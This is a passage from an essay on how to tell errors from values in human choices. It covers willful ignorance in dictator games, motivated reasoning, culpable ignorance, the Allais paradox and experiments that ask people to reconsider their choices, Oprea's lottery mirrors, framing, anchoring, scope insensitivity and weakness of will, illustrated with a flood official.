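People who avoid information are easier to study than people who twist it, because an experimenter can see whether someone looked. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had one player, the "dictator", choose between two payouts for themselves and a recipient who had no say. In the baseline version, option A paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, while option B paid them $5 each. Spiekermann (2013) reports in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that 74 per cent of dictators gave up the extra dollar and chose B.

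In a second version, A still paid the dictator $6 and B still paid $5, but the screen did not show what the recipient would get. The recipient's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, the recipient got $5 under A and $1 under B, so A was better for both players. The dictator could find out for free by clicking a button. Forty-four per cent of the dictators did not click, and 86 per cent of those took A. Among the dictators who clicked and found that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, only 25 per cent took A.

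A dictator who doesn't know the recipient's payoffs has every reason to take A, since both options give the recipient $3 on average and A pays the dictator a dollar more. The puzzle is why so many didn't click. Suppose a dictator values each of the recipient's dollars at w of their own. When interests conflict, B costs the dictator $1 and gives the recipient $4 more, so the dictator will prefer B if 4w is greater than 1, or w is above 0.25. Clicking is then worth

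½ × (4w − 1)

to that dictator, because half the time it reveals a conflict and leads them to switch to B, and the other half it changes nothing. This is positive for anyone whose w is above 0.25, so anyone who would choose B in the baseline version should click. Someone whose w is below 0.25 will take A whatever the button reveals, and needn't bother.

Comparing the two versions of the experiment separates people who prefer not to know from people who don't care. In the baseline version, 26 per cent of dictators took A, so if only the uncaring didn't press the button, no more than 26 per cent should have stayed ignorant, but 44 per cent did. Different people played the two versions, so we can't identify anyone who changed, but if the two groups were alike, at least 18 per cent of dictators chose not to learn the payoffs and would have been fair had they known them. Dana and his colleagues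 concluded that many people are fair in the baseline version mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Larson and Capra's comment on the original, *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009), confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, which makes it less likely that the dictators were only trying to impress the experimenter.

Many researchers have since run versions of this game. In *Ignorance by choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. They found that 40 per cent avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect others, and that altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common than when participants received the information. They think the evidence is consistent with people looking for an excuse that protects their self-image.

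Individual studies vary widely around the average. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful ignorance in social decisions*, looked at 14 of the published studies and found that the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 per cent. In one experiment they describe, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to actively choose whether to see the payoffs, and fell further when the screen revealed the payoffs unless they declined. A preference for ignorance that depends on a default setting can't be very strong, and some of these participants may just have clicked through. But Grossman and Hua also report that people readily overcome the same default of not seeing the payoffs when ignorance would no longer excuse a selfish choice, which is hard to explain by laziness.

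### Not looking and not caring

Vu and her colleagues relied partly on the finding that people who stay ignorant tend to choose selfishly. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) object that they would do so whatever their motive for staying ignorant. Once a participant has failed to look, the selfish option is the only sensible one, so someone who wasn't paying attention makes the same choices as someone looking for an excuse.

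To separate the possible reasons for not looking, the study had the same people make several decisions over about ten days, with the payoffs sometimes visible and sometimes hidden. In one setting, participants divided money between themselves and a charity, and 22.5 per cent left the charity's payoff hidden. In another, they divided money between two charities, with no stake of their own, and 20.4 per cent still didn't look. In the last setting, one option gave a charity more money at nobody's expense, and 13.5 per cent didn't check which option it was. Those participants had no need of an excuse, so they were probably not paying attention.

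About 41 per cent of the people who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake had looked in both of the other settings. Roughly half of these had been generous when they could see all the payoffs, as someone seeking an excuse would be, and most of the rest were selfish either way. By this count, excuse-seeking explains only about 21 per cent of the ignorance in the setting that resembles the original game. A third of it came from people who didn't look in any setting, and another 19 per cent from people who seemed to dislike making trade-offs, even between two charities. These shares are rough, as tho Pesch and her colleagues acknowledge. Their participants were less likely to stay ignorant than those in most earlier studies, and the less prosocial ones were more likely to drop out.

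The residents of the flooded town should therefore be careful about what they infer from the unopened report. The official may have been avoiding it, had no interest in it, or had two hundred other emails to read.

### Unequal standards and convenient memories

The official who reads the report and finds fault with it is engaging in motivated reasoning, which means forming or defending a belief because one wants it to be true or useful. The psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the classic account, distinguishes the goal of reaching an accurate conclusion from "directional" goals, which favour a particular conclusion. According to Kunda, people with directional goals try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. They feel objective because they don't notice that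 the goal has influenced which memories they searched and which standards they applied.

Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, lists the main ways that people's desires distort their beliefs. People seek out evidence for the conclusion they favour, hold it to a lower standard than evidence against it, and remember it better. An experiment that Kunda published in 1987 shows both this double standard and its limits. As Tappin, Pennycook and Rand describe in *Bayesian or biased?*, she showed people research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical of the research than men or women who drank little, but they also substantially raised their estimate of their own risk. A researcher who recorded only their criticism would therefore have overestimated the bias.

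People can also apply unequal standards when judging fairness. Spiekermann describes an experiment by James Konow in which pairs of participants each stuffed ten envelopes. Konow credited one member of each pair with more money per envelope, told both that the difference was arbitrary, and let the better-credited one divide the total. These participants kept 59 per cent on average, which may have been plain selfishness. Konow then asked them to divide money between two strangers with the same unequal credits. They still gave more to the better-credited stranger, although they had nothing to gain. Participants who had only divided money between strangers split it equally. Some of the first group had apparently come to believe in the principle that had benefited them, though Spiekermann notes that they may just have identified with the stranger in their old position.

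The evidence on memory mostly concerns flattering facts about oneself. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, cite several experiments in which people recalled good news about their IQ test results or investments better than bad news. They also tested whether people who had to argue for one side of a political question would remember more of the information that supported it, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. It is quite plausible that an official would forget the alarming page of a report, but there is less evidence for this kind of forgetting than for avoiding the report altogether.

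### When prior beliefs look like motives

Most evidence of motivated reasoning in politics has a serious weakness, which is that people who want different things usually also believe different things to begin with. Suppose two people read a study that finds that a policy doesn't work. Both think that 80 per cent of such studies are sound, that a sound study always gets the right answer, and that an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. The first person was 90 per cent sure beforehand that the policy works. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, that person should now think the chance that the study is sound is

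(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.44.

The second person was 90 per cent sure that the policy doesn't work, and should put the chance that the study is reliable at 88 per cent. The second person trusts the study twice as much as the first, and neither has been influenced by what they want.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the two usual experiments on such reasoning share a problem. In one, researchers describe the same study to every participant but vary whether its result suits the participant's politics. In the other, they vary which party endorses a piece of information. Either change affects how believable the information is to the participant as well as how welcome it is, so a difference in responses doesn't show that a motive caused it.

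Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided this problem. If both people in the example had thought the policy was as likely to work as not, they would both have put the chance that the study was sound at 80 per cent, whatever it found. Thaler therefore designed each question so that participants would think the two possible findings equally likely. He told them, for instance, that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants had to give a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. Then they saw a message that the true answer was greater, or less, than their guess. It came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and they had to say how likely it was to be from True News. More accurate answers gave them a better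 chance of a $10 bonus.

A participant who thinks the two answers are equally likely learns nothing about the source from either message. Yet in a sample of 987 Americans, participants who preferred one party rated messages that suited that party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was larger among strong partisans. Ratings of messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Thaler found the same pattern in a new sample a year later.

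When Thaler let participants guess again, they were more likely to follow a message that suited their party. Cheering for their side doesn't seem to explain this, because people who wanted to do that could have done it in their first guess and would then have had no reason to move further. The second screen might also have made them think harder, and thinking harder might have led them to more partisan answers. Thaler can't entirely exclude this, though participants spent about as long on unwelcome messages as on welcome ones.

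Thaler's experiment shows that the motive exists, but not how much political disagreement it explains, because the experiment removes the differences in prior belief that Tappin and his colleagues emphasise. In *Bayesian or biased?*, they kept those differences and allowed for them. They gave participants signals, correct two-thirds of the time, about whether political claims were true, and compared the participants' later beliefs with those that Bayes' rule would give. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the correct answer, and there was little sign that they were more politically biased. That counts against the popular theory that clever people are especially good at fooling themselves.

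Little and Nunnari instead varied the order of the information, which should make no difference to someone who reasons by Bayes' rule. They told some participants which party's politicians supported a ballot proposition before giving them a reason for or against it, and told others afterwards. If party loyalty distorted how people read the reasons, the endorsement would have mattered more when it came first, but it didn't. In a second experiment, they randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people assigned to argue for the proposition were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12 per cent. So having to defend a position may distort a person's judgment more than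 belonging to a party does. An official who had publicly defended last year's cuts to the flood barriers would be less able to judge the engineers' report fairly than one who had only voted for the party that made the cuts.

### When ignorance is culpable

Spiekermann argues that people have a duty to find things out when doing so is easy and the answer would help a well-meaning person do more good. The dictator game clearly meets both conditions, because clicking the button is easy and a dictator who clicks and then chooses fairly raises the recipient's average payoff from $3 to $5. But people can neglect a duty without realising they have it, and philosophers disagree about whether we can blame them for that.

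Michael Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), and Gideon Rosen, in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), argue that blame must trace back to a moment when the person knowingly did wrong. Someone who acts wrongly out of ignorance is to blame for the act only if they are to blame for being ignorant. Since people can't choose their beliefs directly, they are to blame for being ignorant only if it resulted from something they did or failed to do earlier, such as not opening a report. If they didn't know that this was wrong either, we have to ask whether they were to blame for that ignorance, and so on. The regress stops only at something the person did while knowing that they shouldn't, and if there was no such moment, they are not to blame. Rosen gives the example of an ancient Hittite lord who owned slaves in a society where nobody questioned slavery. In a later paper he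 adds that knowing wrongdoing is so hard to identify that we are rarely entitled to be confident in blaming anyone.

On this view, all culpable ignorance begins with weakness of will, when a person judges that they should investigate and doesn't. That would fit the strong claim quite well, because all ignorance would then be either innocent or the result of a fault that one can criticise without questioning anyone's values.

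Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), and Elizabeth Harman, in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), deny that people who act from ignorance are to blame only if they knowingly did something wrong earlier. They think we can blame people for acts that show too little concern for what matters morally, and that ignorance can show this too. Arpaly imagines Solomon, a boy from a remote farming community who believes that women are bad at abstract thought. He has never met a woman who studied anything abstract, and his belief is an honest mistake. But if he still believes it after studying alongside brilliant women at university, his belief begins to look like contempt. He need never have thought "I ought to reconsider this" and refused. Harman mainly discusses ignorance of moral truths, and she accepts that ordinary ignorance of the facts often excuses people.

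Arpaly and Harman seem more persuasive about the official who never thinks to open the report. Rosen would have to look for some earlier lapse, and might not find one. Yet the same official would probably have opened an email from the hospital where their own child was a patient, because what we think to check depends on what we care about. But people also overlook things they care about a great deal. The participants who didn't look even when one option simply gave a charity more money had nothing to gain by staying ignorant. A single oversight is therefore weak evidence of indifference. Stronger evidence would be that the official regularly missed reports about the residents but never missed one about the budget.

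Someone can agree with Rosen about blame and still think the official's values are at fault. Perhaps the official had a callous upbringing and never had a chance to know better. That might be a reason not to blame them, but they would still be just as indifferent to the residents.

### How to count these cases

When the correction test is applied to the final decision, it treats avoided information like any other missing information. About three-quarters of the dictators choose fairly when they are told what the recipient will get. Vu and her colleagues measured the drop in altruism relative to people who received the information, so the test would classify the whole drop as factual error and leave none of it in the residue.

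But the dictators first had to decide whether to click. They knew the odds and that the button was free, so those who avoided the answer had no false belief to correct at that point. One way to understand their choice is to separate caring about other people from caring about one's self-image, as *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* does with a model developed by Roland Bénabou and others. Suppose a dictator values the recipient's dollars at only 0.1 of their own but would feel 80 cents' worth of guilt about knowingly taking A at the recipient's expense. If they know that interests conflict, A is worth 6 + 0.1 − 0.8 = 5.3 to them and B is worth 5 + 0.5 = 5.5, so they choose B and look fair. If they can avoid knowing, they take A without clicking, which is worth 6.3 to them on average, compared with 6.0 if they click. Applying the correction test to the final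 decision makes this dictator look considerate, even though they care very little about the recipient.

It therefore helps to also ask whether the person would still have had the false belief if they had cared properly about the people affected. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the same dictator would click. For the official whose belief is 0.05, the two questions give the following results.

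| Why the official believes 0.05 | If told the true figure | If the official gave the residents full weight | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineers never sent a report | Evacuates | Would still believe 0.05 | Factual error |
| Meant to open the report and forgot | Evacuates | Might well have forgotten anyway | Factual error caused by an execution error |
| Left it unopened to avoid having to act | Evacuates | Would have opened it | Both a factual error and a fault in values |
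| Left it unopened because the residents' losses hardly mattered | Does not evacuate | Would have opened it | Fault in values |
| Read it and explained it away | Evacuates | Depends on what the official wanted to protect | Factual and reasoning error, sometimes also a fault in values |

The last row is the hardest to settle, because motivated reasoning is mostly unconscious and there may be no earlier decision to examine. The desire behind a belief isn't always bad, either. A father who can't accept that his son is dying is mistaken because he loves him, and many people would even approve of his believing it. Cusimano and Lombrozo, in *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, describe an experiment about a newly married man whose evidence put his chance of divorce at 70 per cent. Participants judged him more justified in believing that the chance was zero than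 in believing the evidence.

Such a belief involves a fault in values when it harms other people and the believer gives that harm too little weight. Williams notes that many theorists consider partisan bias rational in a practical sense, because being well informed about politics brings an individual little benefit, while sharing the beliefs of one's side can bring friends and status. A voter who keeps a false belief for these benefits is putting their own interests ahead of other people's, though probably without noticing. If they would give up the belief on seeing how much harm it did, the fault is mainly in their reasoning, but if they would rather keep their friends, it is in their values as well.

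## Errors of reasoning, and how to tell a bias from a preference

The official who reasoned that evacuation would probably be a waste seemed to have made a reasoning error by leaving the size of the possible loss out of the comparison. But suppose the official replies that they did consider the size of the loss, and just dislike accepting a sure cost to avoid a loss that will probably never come. The decision would then look like the result of an attitude to risk, and it wouldn't be obvious that the official had made a mistake.

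To call a pattern of choices a bias, we need a standard that the choices ought to meet. Some standards are hard to dispute. An official who thinks a flood with a power cut is more likely than a flood is wrong whatever they want, because every flood with a power cut is a flood. Expected utility, the formula behind the officials' sums, is more open to dispute. It allows for a good deal of caution, so a family can sensibly buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average, because losing the house would hurt them far more than paying the premiums. But it doesn't allow for every kind of caution, and when someone's choices don't fit, the person may be making a mistake or the formula may be the wrong standard.

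There are a few ways to tell whether a choice reflects a bias or a preference. We can show the person how the choice conflicts with the standard of rational choice and see whether they withdraw it. We can simplify the problem and see whether the pattern disappears, as it should if the person was only confused by the complexity. We can also test for the pattern where the supposed preference couldn't apply, for instance by checking whether an apparent attitude to risk shows up in a problem that involves no risk. Economists and psychologists have tried all of these, mostly with lotteries, because the experimenter can prevent most factual errors by stating the probabilities.

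### The Allais problem

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous problem of this kind. In the usual modern version, you first choose between a guaranteed $1 million and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many people take the guaranteed million. You then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and otherwise you get nothing. Many of the same people now choose the gamble on $5 million. Both choices seem sensible, since even a small risk of missing out on a guaranteed fortune is frightening, whereas 10 per cent and 11 per cent feel about the same.

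But no one can make both choices and follow the formula. Let U(0), U(1) and U(5) be the values a person puts on nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Taking the certain million means that

U(1) > 0.10 × U(5) + 0.89 × U(1) + 0.01 × U(0).

Subtracting 0.89 × U(1) from both sides gives

0.11 × U(1) > 0.10 × U(5) + 0.01 × U(0).

Preferring the 10 per cent chance of $5 million to the 11 per cent chance of $1 million means that

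0.10 × U(5) + 0.90 × U(0) > 0.11 × U(1) + 0.89 × U(0).

Subtracting 0.89 × U(0) from both sides gives

0.10 × U(5) + 0.01 × U(0) > 0.11 × U(1),

which is the exact opposite of what the certain million required. This is true whatever numbers we put in for U, so we can't explain the two choices by supposing that the person is unusually greedy or unusually cautious about money. Either they have made an error or they care about something that these three outcomes leave out.

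Allais tried the problem on Leonard Savage over lunch in Paris in 1952, during a conference where Savage was presenting what became the standard version of expected utility theory. Savage gave the common pair of answers, which broke one of his own axioms. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) recounts that he later changed his mind after imagining the options as a lottery with 100 tickets. With the prizes used here, his table looks like this:

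| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble instead of the certain million | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| 10% chance of $5 million | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Whether you are choosing between the top two rows or the bottom two, your choice makes no difference if one of tickets 12 to 100 is drawn, so Savage ignored those tickets. With the remaining eleven, you face the same question in both cases, whether to give up a million for ten chances in eleven of five million. Savage would not, so he switched to the 11 per cent chance of a million and said he had corrected an error. He admitted that his original answers still attracted him.

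Dietrich and his colleagues question what error Savage had made. He had known all the prizes and probabilities from the start. His first answers were intuitive, so they didn't come from a slip in reasoning, and there is no sign that he acted against his better judgment. He had found another way of looking at the problem and liked the choice it led to. The algebra shows only that his two choices conflicted, not that he changed the right one. Someone else could look at the same table, decide that ten chances in eleven of $5 million are too good to miss, and give up the certain million instead.

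A person can also defend both choices by saying that "nothing" isn't the same outcome in every row. Going home with nothing after turning down a certain million would be much worse than going home with nothing after a long shot failed. Suppose someone values nothing at 0, $1 million at 1, $5 million at 1.2, and nothing after turning down a certain million at −2. The gamble is then worth

0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.99,

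which is just less than the certain million. The 10 per cent chance of $5 million is worth 0.12, which is just more than the 0.11 for the chance of $1 million. Both choices now satisfy the formula, and what looked like a reasoning error has become a strong dislike of regret, which belongs in U.

This defence could excuse any choice, because we can always add a suitable feeling to one of the outcomes. To accept it, we need some evidence that people have the feeling and would still act on it after thinking the problem through.

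### Asking people to reconsider

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave Allais's problem to 29 people, 59 per cent of whom made the common pair of choices. According to Dietrich and his colleagues, those people then read an argument for Savage's position by a fictional Dr S, while the rest read an argument for Allais's position by a fictional Dr A. Each person read only the argument against their own choices, and could then choose again. Most people in both groups kept their original choices, and Dr A was slightly more persuasive than Dr S. This is some evidence against the view that the common choices are a mistake people would be glad to correct, though 29 people making hypothetical choices can't settle much.

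*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites a later replication in which 147 participants made choices for real money. At first, 60 of them broke Savage's rule. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 changed their choices to follow the rule. But 33 of the other 87 switched to breaking it after reading Allais's argument, so the number breaking the rule rose only from 60 to 61.

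The kind of violation did change. Before the arguments, the rule-breakers were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse, in which people gamble where Allais's choosers play safe and vice versa. We would expect an even split from carelessness. The experimenters had shown the prizes against numbered tickets, much as Savage did, and this may have made the problem simple enough to remove the usual predominance of Allais's pattern. After the arguments, 50 of the 61 rule-breakers showed Allais's pattern. Most people who had started with the reverse pattern gave it up. Nobody had offered them an argument for it, and it is hard to think of one. Participants seem to have treated the reverse pattern as a mistake, while many found Allais's pattern worth keeping or adopting once they had heard a reason for it.

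People feel some pressure to agree with an expert's argument. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) instead confronted people with rules they had chosen for themselves. They offered 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, six rules of consistent choice, such as transitivity, which says that if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C. Adopting a rule meant letting it make a choice that could determine the participant's pay. The researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, to catch people who would agree to anything. On average, about 85 per cent of participants adopted each rule and about 10 per cent adopted its opposite.

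Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which the researchers had picked because people tend to break the rules in them. Participants who had adopted a rule were no less likely to break it. They did so 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who hadn't adopted it, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers then showed participants each conflict and let them change the lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. In 47 per cent of 468 conflicts, participants changed their lottery choices to fit the rule. They dropped the rule in 13 per cent and left the conflict as it was in 37 per cent.

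Nielsen and Rehbeck count the 47 per cent as mistakes by the participants' own standards, which is the correction test's criterion. The 37 per cent are harder to explain. Some participants may have been tired, or unable to see the conflict even with an explanation on the screen. Others may have approved of the rule in general but still preferred their own choice in this case, as people often do with moral rules.

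Nielsen and Rehbeck's online follow-up with 500 people raises a more serious doubt. It tested only the independence rule, under which someone who prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. When participants had adopted the rule but made lottery choices that broke it, they changed the choices to fit in 31 per cent of cases. But participants who had adopted the opposite of the rule changed their choices to fit that just as often, so some may have been deferring to whatever rule was on the screen. Participants with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the independence rule (36 per cent against 17), while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. If breaking the rule were a plain mistake, we might expect more reflective people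 to be keener to correct it.

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the original laboratory data one rule at a time. They found only two of the six rules for which participants were reliably more willing to correct their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite. These were transitivity and the rule that removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change which of the others you prefer. They then ran a new experiment on the second rule with 451 people and confirmed the result, though the effect was smaller. They suggest that some of the other rules are too complicated for people to notice when they have broken them. Their comparison is also weak where few people had adopted the opposite rule. For example, participants corrected 79 per cent of their conflicts with the rule that you should choose the same way when the same options come up again, but there were only seven conflicts with the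 opposite rule for comparison.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd rules in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment had made the proper ones look better than they were. They left the absurd rules out, let participants reconsider choices whether or not they had adopted the rule, and showed which prizes the two options would pay on the same draw. Allais's choosers most directly break the rule that a choice between two options shouldn't change when a prize common to both is replaced with a different common prize. Only 40 per cent of participants adopted this rule, compared with 82 per cent in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment.

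Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the participant in the end accepted the rule and corrected the choices, and as intentional if the participant in the end rejected the rule and still broke it. About 70 per cent of the violations that fitted either description were intentional. The exception was the rule against choosing an option with a worse chance of winning, for which mistakes were about as common as intentional violations.

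Even that rule is easier to break on purpose than it sounds. One of their options offered a 20 per cent chance of €30 and a 42 per cent chance of €9. The other was worse because it had the same chance of €30 but only a 38 per cent chance of €9. But on one draw in five, the better option paid nothing when the worse one would have paid €30, and someone who dreaded that outcome could prefer the worse option. In an earlier experiment with the same odds and smaller prizes, 42 per cent of 90 people chose the worse option.

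"Intentional" may be too strong a word for some of these cases, since a participant who never understood a rule would also decline it and leave their choices alone. If regret were the main reason for breaking the rules, people should have broken them more often when the two options' prizes were lined up in a table than when they were given in a list, but Herweg and colleagues found no systematic difference between the two formats.

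The general method of asking people to reconsider their choices has made rule violations look mostly like mistakes in one experiment and mostly deliberate in another, depending on which rules the researchers offered and how they presented them. We can learn something about particular choices this way, but we can't determine what share of human inconsistency is error.

### Taking the risk away

Someone's attitude to risk can explain their choices only when those choices involve risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, used this to test Daniel Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, the leading account of how people choose between lotteries. Under this theory, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, and feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. They typically value a 10 per cent chance of $25 at more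 than $2.50, its average payout, but a 90 per cent chance of $25 at less than $22.50. We could interpret these valuations as tastes, with people enjoying long shots and hating the thought that a near-certainty might fail.

Oprea compared each lottery with what he called a mirror, a guaranteed payment described in a way that made it resemble the lottery. The mirror of a 10 per cent chance of $25 was 10 per cent of $25, which is worth $2.50 to everyone, whatever their attitude to risk. Yet participants misvalued the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries. They also showed apparent loss aversion when they could not lose anything, and the people who made these errors with mirrors tended to show the same patterns with lotteries. Oprea infers that much of the behaviour prospect theory describes comes from the difficulty of working out what a complicated option is worth.

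If he is right, much of what economists have recorded as people's attitudes to risk is closer to miscalculation. An adviser who respected those attitudes would be basing advice on their clients' mistakes.

Critics soon questioned whether participants had understood the mirrors. The research-methods blog Data Colada set out this objection after its author and three colleagues reanalysed Oprea's data. Three-quarters of the participants had got at least some of the comprehension questions wrong, and they did worse on questions about mirrors than on questions about lotteries. People in this group were also far more likely than those in earlier experiments to put a higher value on a plainly worse option. Among the remaining quarter, the median value for a mirror was correct, but the median value for a lottery still departed from the average payout in the way prospect theory predicts. We would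 expect this pattern if people do have tastes about risk and confusion had hidden the difference between mirrors and lotteries.

Oprea replied in 2025 that the critics had exaggerated the confusion, and that his result held for the mean even among the quarter who made no comprehension errors. The median can hide errors that the mean shows. If 60 people out of 100 value the mirror at the correct $2.50 and the other 40 value it at $5, the median is $2.50 but the mean is $3.50. Oprea argues that the real answers were like this, with many correct values and a clear lean towards the errors that prospect theory would predict. In his shorter *Reply to Data Colada*, he adds that he was not rejecting prospect theory, which has always been a description of what people do, but asking what it describes.

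I don't think either side's strongest reading follows from the data.

 

Excluding everyone who failed a comprehension question removes the people most likely to make the errors Oprea was looking for. But a person can be bad at valuing mirrors and also dislike risk, so errors with mirrors don't prove that the same pattern in lotteries is entirely error. The careful quarter are the best evidence for a real taste, since most of them could value mirrors correctly and still departed from the average payout when valuing lotteries. Even they may have found lotteries harder, because arithmetic gives the value of a mirror but only the average payout of a lottery. The mixture of error and taste probably differs from person to person, so an adviser would be wrong about many clients if they treated the pattern as everyone's taste or corrected it for everyone.

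### Framing and anchoring

Sometimes it is easy to see that people have made an error but hard to say what they would have chosen without it. *Laboratory Experiments*, a chapter of an open textbook, describes a problem that Kahneman and Tversky posed about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose to save the 200. Another group had the same options, described by how many people would die. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain outcome.

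Saving 200 out of 600 people is the same as letting 400 die, so the wording shouldn't matter, and hardly anyone would defend a policy that depended on it. But this doesn't tell us which programme to choose. We can't ask the question without a frame, because any description has to mention the living, the dead or both. We could show people both versions together, but they might then settle on whichever they read first. A health minister who wanted to follow the public's considered view would know that the majority under at least one wording was unreliable, but not which one.

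Anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later judgment, creates a similar difficulty. In a 2003 paper, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described asking students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers before saying what they would pay for things like wine and chocolates. Students with higher digits offered more, though none of them would have said the digits had anything to do with the wine. When an anchor distorts an estimate of a river's height, we can correct the estimate by measuring the river. We can't measure what a bottle of wine is worth to a student in the same way, and some economists doubt there is any prior preference to find.

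### Counting victims

People can also mistake a bias for a value, or a value for a bias, in moral choices, where the mistake can affect many more people. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to prevent migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000, so respondents seem to have barely noticed the number. One common explanation is that they pictured a single bird covered in oil and based their answer on how that made them feel. If so, anyone who thinks each bird matters would have made a reasoning error.

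But the answers may reflect what the respondents valued. Perhaps they wanted to give a fair amount to a good cause, and $80 was what they could spare. Or they may have cared about preventing this kind of disaster and not thought it much worse when more birds died. We can't call either an error just because someone who valued every bird equally would have answered differently.

The tests for lotteries can help here. We could show one person all three numbers and see whether they want to change their answers. We could also use much smaller numbers, such as two birds and four, in case 200,000 was too large to imagine. A more demanding test resembles Savage's table. If saving 2,000 birds is really worth $80 to someone and saving 200,000 is worth $88, they should offer about $8 to save the other 198,000 once the first 2,000 are safe. If they offer another $80, they contradict their earlier answers,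 and we can point this out without telling them how much to care about birds.

Some people have defended insensitivity to numbers even where human lives are at stake. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek imagined having a drug that could save either one person who needed all of it or five people who each needed a fifth. He said he would toss a coin, because each of the six stands to lose only their own life and nobody suffers the loss of five. Most people find this hard to accept, but Taurek had considered the numbers and didn't think they should decide the matter.

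An official who spends no more to protect 200 residents than to protect 20 might say that, as a matter of principle, the numbers don't matter. We could test this by asking what the official would do if the 200 included their family and friends and the 20 were strangers, and then the reverse. If the official counts the numbers only when doing so favours their own side, the principle was probably an excuse. But if the official would toss a coin in every case, and still would after seeing the figures side by side, more information and better reasoning are unlikely to change the decision, and anyone who objects has to argue that the other 180 people ought to count.

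## Weakness of will and errors of execution

The procrastinator, who put off the evacuation order, and the careless official, who sent it to the wrong district, had both judged correctly what to do. Their faults look the easiest to separate from values, because both agree with their critics about what they should have done. Nobody wanted the order to go to the wrong district, but the procrastinator did, in a sense, do what they wanted that evening, so anyone who calls the delay a fault has to explain why what they wanted then shouldn't count.

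### How anyone can act against their own judgment

Aristotle thought it was obvious that people give in to temptation against their own judgment, but explaining how they do so is surprisingly hard. Donald Davidson gave the puzzle its modern form in *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970). By his definition, a person acts weakly if they do one thing intentionally, believe they could do another, and judge that the other would be better, all things considered.

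Two principles that sound true seem to rule out weakness of will. The first is that people who want to do x more than y, and are free to do either, will do x if they intentionally do either. The second is that people who judge x better than y want to do x more. An official who is free to evacuate or wait, and judges evacuating better, must then want to evacuate more and so won't intentionally wait. This argument doesn't depend on any assumption about what is good, unlike Socrates' argument for much the same conclusion.

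Davidson kept both principles and argued that weakness doesn't break them, because a person can judge an action to be better either conditionally or unconditionally. The official may judge that evacuation is better given the forecast, the engineers' figures and everything else they know, which is a conditional judgment. The official may also judge unconditionally that waiting is better, and Davidson thought that only an unconditional judgment leads to action. A rational person derives the unconditional judgment from the one that takes every reason into account. As *Davidson on Actions* summarises his view, the weak person derives it from a narrower judgment, such as that waiting would spare them an unpleasant phone call. A strong desire causes them to do this without giving them a sufficient reason for it.

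If Davidson is right, weakness of will is very close to a reasoning error, since the official has all the premises and fails to draw the conclusion they support. But as Tenenbaum notes, many philosophers doubt that the weak person makes an unconditional judgment in favour of what they do. The procrastinator may make another cup of coffee while thinking, without reservation, "I should be giving that order now".

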